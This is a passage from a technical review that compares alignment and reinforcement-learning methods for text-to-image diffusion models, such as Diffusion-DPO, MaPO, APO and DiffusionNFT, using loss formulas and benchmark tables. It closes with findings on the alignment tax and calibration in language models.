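DSPO uses a pairwise loss on SDXL, so comparing it with Diffusion-DPO is in effect a comparison of two pairwise losses. The two methods perform about equally well. DSPO is ahead by 3 to 4 points on HPS and ImageReward, Diffusion-DPO is ahead by about 1 point on PickScore, and the other two scores are practically tied. SFT is the only method in the table that uses the pretraining loss alone, and the only one that made the model worse.

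### Rising errors on the preferred images

Diffusion-DPO is meant to make the model denoise preferred images more accurately and rejected images less accurately. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the denoising error on both kinds of image while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Diffusion-SDPO*, and found that both errors tended to rise. The loss still fell because it depends only on the difference between the two errors, and the error on rejected images rose faster. Language models trained with DPO have the same problem when the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely.

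The cause is also similar. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the denoising errors on the winner and the loser. Leaving aside a factor that affects both gradients equally, a small training step of size η changes the winner's error by approximately

change in winner's error ≈ −η · (‖g_w‖² − λ · g_w·g_l)

In ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the loser's weight λ is 1. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is long enough, the second term outweighs the first and the winner's error rises. Fu and colleagues prevent this by reducing the loser's weight to

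λ_safe = (1 − μ) · ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

with an upper limit of 1. If the inner product is zero or negative, the loser's gradient does no harm and keeps its full weight. The number μ, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin. For example, with ‖g_w‖² = 4 and g_w·g_l = 5, ordinary Diffusion-DPO raises the winner's error by 1·η. A loser's weight of 0.8 would leave the error unchanged. With μ = 0.9, the value used for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weight drops to 0.08 and the error falls by 3.6·η.

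Computing these gradients for all the network's weights would lengthen a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which training computes anyway, and this adds only about one second. The safeguard works with any method that compares winners with losers. The table shows average ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts with and without it. DMPO is the reverse-KL variant of Diffusion-DPO.

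| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With safeguard | SDXL | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | −0.14 | – | 0.74 | – |
| SFT | 0.58 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DSPO | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| DMPO | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard lifts Diffusion-DPO to roughly the level of SFT. This may be because an update that gives the loser's gradient only a small fraction of its usual weight comes mostly from the winner and so resembles SFT, which already works well on this model. DSPO gains little, as expected, since the rejected image has hardly any influence in that method. On SDXL, where imitating the winners is harmful, the safeguard uses a margin of 0.6 for all three methods. Diffusion-DPO and DMPO gain much less there than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DSPO's gain is again small. Diffusion-DPO's aesthetic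 score falls slightly, from 6.01 to 5.98.

A rising error on preferred images is a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean the images are worse. Diffusion-DPO scored above the unaligned Stable Diffusion 1.5 even though both errors had risen. With longer training, its scores levelled off or declined, and the images became oversaturated and developed odd textures. With the safeguard, the scores kept improving and then stabilised at a higher level.

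Fu and colleagues saw the most serious damage on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion weights, which they trained on 186,000 of their own preference pairs. Diffusion-DPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23 and its ImageReward from 0.99 to −0.78. With the safeguard and the same learning rate, the scores instead rose to 0.71 and 1.11. GenEval was not used in this training, so the drop in its score reflects a loss of ability that the model had before alignment.

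Lowering Diffusion-DPO's learning rate to one hundredth of the original also prevented the collapse, but left FLUX.1-dev almost unchanged. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary method is either destructive or ineffective on large flow-matching models. However, they tried only these two rates, and one in between might have worked. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO did much less damage to Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, where the GenEval score fell from 0.89 to 0.88.

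These findings give the mismatch argument some support. Diffusion-DPO can increase the denoising error on preferred images, which is the pretraining loss on those images. But the remedy keeps the pairwise logistic loss and only limits the influence of the rejected image. On FLUX.1-dev, this was enough to turn a collapse into an improvement.

### Adding the pretraining loss or changing the divergence

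MaPO restrains the rejected image in a different way. Hong and colleagues start from the denoising loss on the preferred image and add a term that compares it with the rejected one:

L = e(x_w) − (1/β) · log σ( φ(e(x_w)) − φ(e(x_l)) ), where φ(e) = (e/(exp(e) − 1))^β

As before, e is the squared error in predicting the noise. The function φ falls from 1 for a perfect prediction towards 0 for a very bad one. The difference between two values of φ therefore cannot exceed 1, so making the model ever worse at denoising the rejected image brings little gain. The corresponding difference in Diffusion-DPO has no upper limit.

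Hong and colleagues aligned SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and compared it with published versions of other methods.

| Average score on Pick-a-Pic prompts | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL without alignment | 22.4 | 30.0 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 22.0 | 29.6 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.9 | 31.1 | 6.03 |
| MaPO | 22.9 | 31.2 | 6.34 |

MaPO clearly beat Diffusion-DPO on the aesthetic score and was otherwise level with it. The comparison with SFT is more relevant to the mismatch argument. SFT and MaPO both train on the denoising error of the preferred images, but MaPO also uses the rejected ones. SFT lowered all three scores, while MaPO raised them. The two models may differ in other settings, but the result suggests that on SDXL the pretraining loss is useful only when preferred images are contrasted with rejected ones.

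MaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO was greater on tasks whose training images looked less like SDXL's own. Hong and colleagues built preference pairs for three such tasks (safer pictures, a cartoon style and the depiction of East Asian people) and used two vision-language models as judges. MaPO was roughly level with Diffusion-DPO on the East Asian images and furthest ahead on the cartoon style. Hong and colleagues attribute Diffusion-DPO's weaker results to its reference model, but MaPO's extra denoising loss would also help a model learn an unfamiliar style.

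MaPO also trained faster than Diffusion-DPO. It has no reference model to run, so one pass through the data took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less memory. These savings don't show whether the model learns more from each image.

DMPO keeps the reference model and the comparison of denoising errors, and it is no closer to the pretraining loss than Diffusion-DPO. Li and colleagues still report that it outperforms SFT and DSPO on most scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward for Pick-a-Pic prompts was 0.54 for DMPO, 0.50 for SFT, 0.47 for DSPO and 0.08 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, DMPO reached 0.86 and Diffusion-DPO 0.76, while SFT and DSPO were below 0.70. The gap between DMPO and Diffusion-DPO was much smaller on the more recent Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where DMPO scored 1.25 and Diffusion-DPO 1.22.

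It is hard to say how much of this comes from the reverse KL divergence. Li and colleagues trained DMPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and evaluated the best model from the run, but they used the published version of Diffusion-DPO unchanged. When Fu and colleagues reimplemented DMPO for Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used a learning rate a thousand times lower (10⁻⁸), and their version scored 0.28 on ImageReward, compared with 0.58 for SFT. The two papers therefore rank DMPO and SFT in opposite orders on the same base model.

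Scores from different papers aren't comparable either, even for the same unmodified model. Li and colleagues measured an ImageReward of 0.51 for unaligned SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while Fu and colleagues measured 0.74, although both used 50 denoising steps and the same guidance strength. SFT then raised the score to 0.58 in Li and colleagues' experiments but lowered it to 0.60 in Fu and colleagues'. The poor result that Zhu and colleagues got with SFT is therefore not inevitable, and probably depends on how long and how strongly one trains.

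### Drift away from natural images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer another explanation for the damage Diffusion-DPO does. Almost all arrangements of pixels look like noise, and natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all arrangements. Moving along the surface changes one plausible image into another, while moving off it produces distorted pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that because Diffusion-DPO measures denoising errors the same way in every direction, it penalizes moves off the surface too little and moves along it too much.

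One illustrative experiment used a small diffusion model trained on points from a circle in a 32-dimensional space, with the points on the right half preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved the model's output towards the right half, but many of the generated points no longer lay on the circle. Diffusion-KTO and another variant, InPO, had the same problem.

Their own method, APO, replaces the squared length of a prediction error δ with

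R(δ) = ‖δ‖² + λ · ‖Jᵀδ‖²

The matrix J describes how sensitive the reference model's noise prediction is to small changes in the noisy image. According to Wang and colleagues, the prediction is most sensitive to changes that lead off the surface, so the second term gives errors in those directions more weight. With λ = 0.8, an error in a direction where the sensitivity is 3 counts 1 + 0.8 × 3² = 8.2 times as much as one in a direction where it is zero. Setting λ to zero gives Diffusion-DPO. One extra run of the reference model on a slightly perturbed image is enough to estimate the second term.

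On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from the HPS test set, APO reached an ImageReward of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for SFT and 0.34 for Diffusion-DPO. It needed only 900 training steps instead of about 2,000, which cut the computing time from 206 to 113 GPU hours. The new measure of error may not account for all of this saving, because APO used a smaller β than is usual for Diffusion-DPO, and the training recipe pairs a smaller β with a higher learning rate.

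Wang and colleagues also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of 50,000 generated images with those of real photographs. A lower value means a closer match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with Diffusion-KTO, InPO or the safeguarded method of Fu and colleagues raised FID, and Diffusion-DPO raised it most. APO lowered it from about 20 to 16.65. APO also kept images generated from the same prompt more varied than Diffusion-DPO did.

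A higher FID is evidence of a change that preference scores can miss, but it does not prove that images have left the surface of natural images. The reference photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A model that learns to produce polished illustrations because raters liked them would move away from such photographs without producing defective images. The circle experiment shows the drift directly, but on a tiny network.

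If the diagnosis is right, it does not simply favour the pretraining loss, which also measures errors equally in every direction. This does no harm in pretraining, because the average of the correct answers is the best prediction whether or not the loss weights all directions equally. The weighting starts to matter when training deliberately increases some errors, as Diffusion-DPO does for rejected images. Wang and colleagues did not track FID for SFT, which would have been a useful test because it never deliberately increases errors.

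### Scoring models and human raters

Most results so far are scores from models, and these scores are not fully independent of the training data. PickScore was trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that most of these alignment methods were also trained with. A higher PickScore is therefore good evidence that a method fits the preferences in that dataset, but weaker evidence that other people will like the images. The aesthetic score, HPS and ImageReward were trained on other ratings, so an improvement on all of them is more convincing.

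Two of the papers also report human ratings. Li and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare DMPO with unaligned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and each of the other alignment methods. Raters judged which image they preferred overall, which looked better regardless of the prompt, and which matched the prompt better. They favoured DMPO on all three questions. They therefore preferred DMPO, which has a purely pairwise loss, to SFT and DSPO, the two methods closest to the pretraining loss. If the mismatch argument is right, people should also prefer DSPO to Diffusion-DPO, but the study didn't compare those two directly because every comparison included DMPO.

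Wang and colleagues recruited 40 professional participants for a study on SDXL. Each saw 50 sets of three images in random order, one from the unaligned model, one from Diffusion-DPO and one from APO. APO did best on all four criteria, and participants preferred it in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. These results support the claim that APO produces more realistic images than Diffusion-DPO. They don't directly test the role of the pretraining loss, because the study didn't include SFT or DSPO.

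### Speed in reinforcement learning

The strongest quantitative evidence for using the pretraining loss comes from reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues measured how much less computation their method, Advantage Weighted Matching, needed than Flow-GRPO to reach a similar score.

| Base model | Training reward | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 16.5 times |
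| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR accuracy | 19.1 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 34.7 times |
| FLUX | OCR accuracy | 8.5 times |
| FLUX | PickScore | 6.8 times |

A 34.7-fold reduction would cut a run of 100 GPU hours to less than three. The GenEval reduction is less certain because Xue and colleagues give 16.5 in the text but only 8 in the caption of their opening figure, though even 8 would be a large saving.

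Most of Advantage Weighted Matching's speed-up over Flow-GRPO must come from learning more from each image, as one would expect if the clean target makes the training signal less noisy. The difference in compute per image explains little of it. Flow-GRPO generates an image in 10 steps and trains on those 10 steps, while Advantage Weighted Matching uses 14 steps for generation and 6 noise levels for training. If a training pass takes about three times as much compute as a generation pass, the totals are 40 and 32 units per image, which accounts for a factor of only 1.25.

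The two methods also differ in their samplers and in how they weight the noise levels, so the speed-ups cannot be attributed to the target alone.

The results are weaker evidence about the quality of the finished model. On GenEval, Advantage Weighted Matching reached 0.98 and Flow-GRPO 0.95, a gap that a slower method may only need more time to close. GenEval was also the training reward here, whereas Fu and colleagues used it only for evaluation in their FLUX.1-dev experiment. Xue and colleagues state that the faster training did not reduce image quality, but a high GenEval score alone could not establish this, since Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty also reached 0.95 while its other scores fell sharply.

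DiffusionNFT, which also trains on noised copies of finished images, produced similar results. Zheng and colleagues report that it raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Across their comparisons, they found it up to 25 times more efficient. The starting score is low because the model was run without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, it scores 0.63 before any alignment. Some of DiffusionNFT's gain therefore made up for the missing guidance, and the rest improved on the original model. Generating images without guidance also takes roughly half the computation, so some of the efficiency gain does not come from the loss.

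Two separately developed methods have achieved large speed-ups by training on clean images instead of on individual denoising steps. This is good evidence that switching to step likelihoods slows reinforcement learning. Whether the pretraining loss explains the speed-ups depends partly on what counts as the pretraining loss, since Bergmeister and colleagues, who designed Reinforce Adjoint Matching, class the loss in Advantage Weighted Matching as a substitute for it.

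## Experiments on image models that change one component at a time

Several groups have tried to find out why one alignment method beats another by changing one part, such as the training target, the likelihood estimate, the sampler or the weight on each noise level, while keeping most of the method fixed. Their results confirm that a noisy training signal slows learning. They give less support to the idea that fine-tuning with the pretraining loss solves this problem, because guidance, a sampler that needs less compute and the weights on the noise levels often had effects at least as large.

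### A noisy target in ordinary pretraining

The cleanest experiment involves no reward. In their pretraining runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, Xue and colleagues changed only the target, from the clean image to a noisy substitute like DDPO's. They used EDM, a standard codebase for diffusion models, which adds noise without shrinking the image, so x_t = x_0 + t·ε. If x_s is a less noisy copy of the same picture, the noisy target is

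target = x_t − [t²/(t² − s²)]·(x_t − x_s)

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, and noise changes it to 1.4 at s = 0.8 and then to 1.1 at t = 1. The formula gives 1.1 + 0.3/0.36 = 1.93 instead of 0.6. Such errors average out over many noise draws, but their standard deviation at these two noise levels is 1.33.

The network with the noisy target learned in the right direction, but more slowly, and its FID stayed worse on both datasets. Only the target differed, so the extra noise must have slowed the learning.

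The size of the delay doesn't carry over directly to alignment. A policy gradient has another source of noise, because the reward of a finished image is a poor guide to whether any particular denoising step was good. A cleaner target could therefore matter more or less than it does in pretraining, and measuring the difference requires experiments with rewards.

### Likelihood estimates, losses and samplers

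Choi and colleagues ran the broadest set of these experiments. They aligned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval as the reward and varied three components: the policy-gradient loss, the estimate of an image's log-likelihood, and the sampler that generates the training images. The per-step likelihood estimate used in DDPO and Flow-GRPO requires a random (SDE) sampler, while the ELBO estimate works with any sampler. By default, the SDE sampler took 40 steps and the deterministic ODE sampler took 10.

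The losses differ in how strongly they push an image's likelihood up or down. Let A be the image's reward minus the group mean, and let ρ be the image's likelihood under the current model divided by its likelihood under the model that generated it. The simplest loss, exact policy gradient (EPG), multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood by ρ·A. Two further losses, PEPG and PAR, rescale A and add a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the batch. Leaving aside the usual KL penalty, their gradients both work out to

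ρ · (A − log ρ) · ∇log π_θ

The push weakens as a good image becomes more likely and stops when log ρ reaches A. The fourth loss is GRPO.

| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | per step | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.240 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
| EPG | per step | SDE, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 0.263 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
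| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.252 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 0.281 | 5.33 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 | 0.302 | 5.47 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 | 0.289 | 5.33 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 | 0.281 | 5.26 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 | 0.300 | 5.42 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 | 0.272 | 5.10 | 1.03 |

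Choi and colleagues conclude that the ELBO estimate is the dominant factor and that the choice of loss matters little. Only one pair of runs, using EPG with the SDE sampler and no guidance, changes the estimate while holding the loss, sampler and guidance fixed. Replacing the per-step estimate with the ELBO lowered GenEval from 0.92 to 0.90 and ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.75, but raised PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score. The ELBO run was the only one in the study that needed gradient clipping to remain stable. Adding guidance to the per-step run raised all five scores, and it raised PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score by more than the ELBO did.

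Some of these differences may be due to chance. PEPG and PAR have the same gradient, yet with the ODE sampler and identical settings their final scores differed by 0.12 on PickScore and 0.09 on ImageReward. When Choi and colleagues repeated PEPG three times, the standard deviation was 0.01 on GenEval and 0.35 on PickScore. The ELBO changed GenEval by −0.02 and PickScore by +0.61, each about two standard deviations or less. Three repeated runs of PAR averaged 0.263 on HPS, well below the 0.300 in the table.

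The finding about losses is also narrow. EPG, PEPG and PAR all score 0.96 with the ELBO and the ODE sampler, but PEPG and PAR are the same loss in practice, and EPG differs from them only once the model has moved away from the one that generated the batch. With the SDE sampler, scores range from 0.90 for EPG to 0.96 for PEPG, a wider gap than the one between the two estimates. The study did not test a loss that works on a different principle, such as the pairwise comparison in Diffusion-DPO.

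Comparisons between samplers have a similar problem. The settings listed for EPG and PAR give one update per batch with the SDE sampler and two with the ODE sampler. For PEPG they give two with both, although a second table in the appendix lists one for SDE. If PEPG did use the same number of updates with both samplers, the ODE sampler did not improve final quality. GenEval was the same, and the SDE run was better on the other four scores.

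### How much of the speed-up comes from the sampler

The case for the ELBO is stronger on speed. Training with the ELBO reached 0.95 on GenEval 4.68 times faster than Flow-GRPO when it used the ODE sampler, and 1.24 times faster when it used the SDE sampler. Choi and colleagues found that both versions of ELBO training needed a similar number of prompts, but the SDE sampler used four times as many steps per image. Most of the 4.68-fold gain therefore comes from using fewer sampling steps.

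The figure of 1.24 nevertheless understates the ELBO's contribution. Flow-GRPO generated each training image in 10 steps with guidance, which takes about 20 passes through the network. The ELBO run with the SDE sampler needed 40 passes per image and still finished sooner, so it must have learned more from each image. Part of the saving on sampling is also due to the ELBO, since the per-step estimate does not work with a deterministic sampler.

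How much the ODE saves depends on which random sampler it replaces. Choi and colleagues used a basic SDE solver that needs small steps, while Xue and colleagues used a more advanced random solver with 14 steps in their main experiments. When Xue and colleagues trained Advantage Weighted Matching with deterministic and with random sampling, the reward rose at nearly the same rate under both methods, for text rendering as well as for ImageReward.

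PEPG with the ELBO and the ODE sampler needed 90 GPU hours to reach the target, averaged over three runs, and Flow-GRPO needed 423. EPG with the per-step estimate had reached only 0.93, just short of the target, after 750 hours. The eightfold gap between 90 and 750 hours is too large to be due to chance, but it reflects the combined effect of changes in estimate, sampler and loss. Flow-GRPO and per-step EPG both use step likelihoods, yet their GPU hours differ by a factor of almost two, so implementation details matter a good deal.

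### Variance and the weights on noise levels

Choi and colleagues attribute their results to better likelihood estimation, but another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained PEPG with three weightings of the denoising error. The first, (1 − t)/t, makes the error a true bound on the likelihood. The second weights all noise levels equally. The third, which they call adaptive and used in the main experiments, divides each squared error by the current average size of the error, so that very inaccurate predictions don't dominate the update. Training was stable with the equal and adaptive weights but not with the true bound.

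Another experiment compared an estimate from a single noise level with an average over all the levels. The two performed about equally well, even though the average is closer to the ELBO. The method evidently works because it uses a denoising error with a clean target and weights that keep the updates stable, not because its likelihood estimate is accurate.

Xu and colleagues separated the effects of noise and weighting more directly. They measured the 13.8-fold gap in variance between the per-step estimate and the estimate from one finished image on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as the reward. They generated 128 images for each of four prompts in 40 random steps and used the average over all 128 as the reference value. Nearly all of the error was noise, with systematic error making up less than 2% of the total squared error.

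Xu and colleagues trained three versions to test whether reducing the variance of the estimate was enough to improve training. The first used the per-step estimate. The second used the low-variance estimate with the weights that follow from the reward objective, and it became unstable and failed. The third used the low-variance estimate with the weights of Advantage Weighted Matching, and it learned much faster than the first. Reducing the variance therefore sped up training only when combined with suitable weights.

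Their own estimate averages over the whole group of images for a prompt. Its lowest-variance form reduced variance by a further 67.5% relative to the single-image estimate. They did not train with that form because its image weights changed abruptly between denoising steps. A smoother version with more variance and some bias trained more stably.

Adding components one by one also had uneven effects. Xu and colleagues started from DiffusionNFT without a penalty that keeps the model near a running average of its own recent weights, and this version failed after 60 GPU hours. Replacing the single-image estimate with the group average made training more stable but lowered performance. Changing the weight on the learning term improved both stability and performance. With a new weight on the squared term as well, PickScore reached 23.52 after 60 hours, compared with 23.38 after 160 hours for the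 original DiffusionNFT. Part of that gain comes from shorter training rounds, which took 97 seconds each instead of 115.

In Advantage Weighted Matching, which reuses the pretraining loss, the squared term A·‖Δv‖² rewards larger changes Δv in the network's velocity when an image has a negative advantage. Xu and colleagues tried several versions of this term, and those that kept the factor A made training unstable with all three estimates. For the two low-variance estimates, a positive weight concentrated at low noise levels worked best. Advantage Weighted Matching avoids the instability by making only one update per batch, while Δv is still zero, so its stability depends on this update schedule as well as on the loss formula.

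### Independent runs of Advantage Weighted Matching

Choi and colleagues also trained Advantage Weighted Matching themselves, and the results were much worse than those its developers had published.

| Method | GenEval after GenEval training | OCR accuracy after OCR training | ImageReward after OCR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, released model | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Advantage Weighted Matching, rerun | 0.89 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
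| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PEPG with ELBO and ODE | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.34 |

Xue and colleagues had reported 0.985 on GenEval and 0.96 on OCR accuracy. The rerun differed most from the original on the harder GenEval prompts. It scored 0.59 for assigning the right colours to two objects, compared with 0.94 in the original.

These numbers count against the claim that the ELBO is the dominant factor, because Advantage Weighted Matching uses the ELBO and ran with an ODE sampler. They are weaker evidence against Advantage Weighted Matching itself. Flow-GRPO's GenEval result came from its official model, which was trained with guidance for 4,100 rounds, while the rerun was trained without guidance for 200. Xue and colleagues also list no guidance in their main settings, so its absence alone cannot explain the gap between the rerun and their results. But they used a random sampler and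 averaged over six noise levels per image, whereas Choi and colleagues describe Advantage Weighted Matching as using a deterministic sampler and one noise level.

A short run doesn't explain the poor OCR result either, because the rerun covered 7,200 prompts in 100 updates and DiffusionNFT did far better with 3,360 prompts in 70. The low ImageReward may be due to the choice of rewards. Choi and colleagues combined OCR accuracy with PickScore, HPS and a CLIP score for their own method, and adapted DiffusionNFT to a weighted sum of rewards. They say only that Advantage Weighted Matching ran with its reported settings, so it may have trained on OCR accuracy alone. Without guidance, the unaligned model has an ImageReward of −0.58 on a general set of prompts, and a reward for legible text puts little pressure on it to improve the rest of the picture.

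Xu and colleagues obtained a result more favourable to Advantage Weighted Matching, which performed about as well as DiffusionNFT on GenEval and PickScore. On OCR, their own method was twice as fast as Advantage Weighted Matching and three times as fast as DiffusionNFT, so Advantage Weighted Matching was faster than DiffusionNFT, the reverse of the order in the rerun. Some of the competing methods ran with their official settings instead of common ones, so this comparison is not fully controlled either.

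The method is sensitive to its settings. In Xue and colleagues' own records, an early configuration took 91 GPU hours to reach a PickScore of 23.02, while the final configuration, with the same kind of loss, reached 23.11 in 28 hours. The GenEval speed-up over Flow-GRPO also rose from 8 to 16.5 times, which is why their paper gives two different figures. Tuning alone can therefore produce a twofold or threefold difference in speed between methods.

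### Instability in DiffusionNFT

Training on noised copies of finished images can also cause problems. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines DiffusionNFT, whose loss has a positive part for good images and a negative part for bad ones. In theory, both parts move the model in the same direction, so either should be enough, but in the paper's experiments, training with only one of them collapsed.

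Their explanation concerns an assumption in the training target. Take a noisy image x_t and consider all the finished images that could have turned into it when noised. If the model were perfectly consistent, its predicted velocity at x_t would equal the average correct velocity over those images. A real network misses this average by some gap e. Let r be the reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, q its average over the same finished images, and g the covariance between r and the correct velocity. Wan and colleagues show that the first DiffusionNFT update on a batch pushes the velocity along

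2g + (2q − 1)·e

The first term improves the reward. The second, called the consistency force, moves the model towards agreement with its own images where rewards are above average and away from it where they are below. With g = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the model should move by 0.2 at every noisy image, but the total is 0.4 where q = 0.7 and zero where q = 0.3. Where q = 0.7, the positive part alone gives g + q·e = 0.45, and the negative part alone gives g − (1 − q)·e = −0.05, which is the wrong direction. Training on both parts cancels much of the unwanted force across images, but not at each image.

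Ordinary flow matching on the model's own images would produce this pull towards agreement. In this analysis, the harmful term is left over from the pretraining objective, and the rewards scale it and sometimes reverse it. The same must apply to Advantage Weighted Matching, whose learning term is identical up to a constant.

The collapses fit this explanation but don't prove it, since no experiment removed the consistency force alone. Wan and colleagues tested a related question more carefully. DiffusionNFT normally generates its training images with a running average of recent weights, and it collapses without this averaging. The averaged model could help by changing the training images or by serving as an anchor in the loss. They kept the averaged model's images but removed the anchor, and training still collapsed. They then dropped the averaging and made two updates on separate halves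 of each batch, so that the second update pulled the model back towards where it was before the first. This run stayed stable but learned 15.2 times more slowly. The pull towards an earlier model therefore stabilises DiffusionNFT, but too much of it slows learning.

Wan and colleagues propose DiffusionART, which drops noised copies of finished images. For each prompt, it calculates the covariance between the rewards and the generated images, which points from worse images towards better ones. It scales this direction to a fixed size and adds it to the model's earlier velocity predictions along the sampling run (here the velocity points from noise to image). Two updates per batch provide the pull back. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART trained about as efficiently as DiffusionNFT with settings tuned for each task. It matched Flow-GRPO's 500-step reward in 10.0 times fewer steps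 on GenEval, 5.2 times fewer on OCR and 9.6 times fewer on PickScore.

DiffusionART thus matches a method built on pretraining-style noising without using the pretraining target. It probably trains quickly because averaging over all the images for a prompt makes the training signal less noisy. In a variant that learns from pairwise comparisons, pooling 12 pairs into one direction gave a GenEval score of 0.91, compared with 0.78 when each pair had its own direction. This supports the view that a loss can train a model quickly without resembling pretraining if its signal is clean enough.

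### Other models, human raters and diversity

Nearly all of these controlled experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and most trained a small set of added weights instead of the full network. The results on other models compare complete methods. Choi and colleagues raised the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.93 with PEPG, the ELBO and the ODE sampler, but didn't train a per-step version for comparison. Wan and colleagues trained several methods on the same model. DiffusionART reached 0.97, Flow-DPPO (which builds on Flow-GRPO) reached 0.92, and DiffusionNFT reached 0.85. Wan and colleagues kept DiffusionNFT's settings from the smaller model, so its low score may reflect poor tuning. Even so, the advantage of training on noised copies of finished images evidently doesn't transfer automatically to a larger model.

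Human ratings are scarce. Xu and colleagues showed eight people images from three models trained on PickScore, without telling them which method had produced each image. The raters preferred Xu and colleagues' method in 51.4% of decisions, GRPO-Guard in 29.4% and DiffusionNFT in 19.2%. They thus chose GRPO-Guard, which uses the noisy per-step signal with rescaled weights, more often than DiffusionNFT, which stays closer to pretraining. With eight raters and 30 prompts, this is weak evidence about image quality, but it gives no reason to assume that faster training on noised images also produces images that people prefer.

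A larger gap is that the alignment experiments of Choi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues don't measure how much the images for one prompt differ. Choi and colleagues leave diversity metrics to future work. Wan and colleagues trained their image models without a KL penalty towards the original model, so those models could have lost variety despite their high rewards, as Flow-GRPO did without the penalty.

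## Language models measured before and after alignment

Researchers who work on image models mostly ask which alignment method scores best. A larger literature on language models covers what a model loses when developers align it. Researchers who test the same model before and after alignment often find lower scores on older tasks, overconfident answers and less variety. Several experiments are evidence against attributing these problems to the change of objective, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often does the most damage even though it keeps the pretraining loss.

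### The alignment tax

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on chatbot conversations, then aligned it with a reward for helpful and harmless answers. Their tests covered common sense, reading comprehension and translation from French to English.

As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Across all runs and remedies, results varied by up to about 25 points on BLEU (the standard translation score), by about 7 points in reading comprehension, and by little more than one percentage point in common sense. Lin and colleagues compared the aligned model with the instruction-tuned one, so these figures exclude any damage from the earlier fine-tuning.

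A change in the loss function cannot explain this tax, because the main experiments used the same next-token loss as pretraining, applied to different text. The language model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on it. Lin and colleagues report that DPO, which does change the loss, caused a smaller tax, although their DPO models also reached lower rewards.

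The most effective remedy was to average the weights of the model before and after alignment:

θ_avg = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after

At the recommended ratio, α = 0.2, averaging gives a weight of 0.52 if alignment had moved it from 0.50 to 0.60. Early stopping, penalties on weight changes and several other methods also reduced the alignment tax, but they nearly always lost more reward for the same protection. A KL penalty in PPO helped only partly. Replaying pretraining text during alignment, as InstructGPT's developers had done, beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on the other two abilities. Even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data, the replayed sample covered only about 0.03% of the pretraining collection, so it may have contained few examples of some abilities.

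Averaging only the lowest third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the older abilities, so Lin and colleagues developed a version that chooses a separate averaging ratio for each third. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had built from Mistral-7B with SFT and DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2, while common sense hardly changed. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, but they suggest that part of the alignment tax is avoidable, since averaging improved both the win rate and some of the older abilities.

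### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, it should get 70% right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions with two possible answers, but is right only 60% of the time. Its average log loss is −0.6·log 0.7 − 0.4·log 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement if the model can tell how confident it is before it starts to answer.

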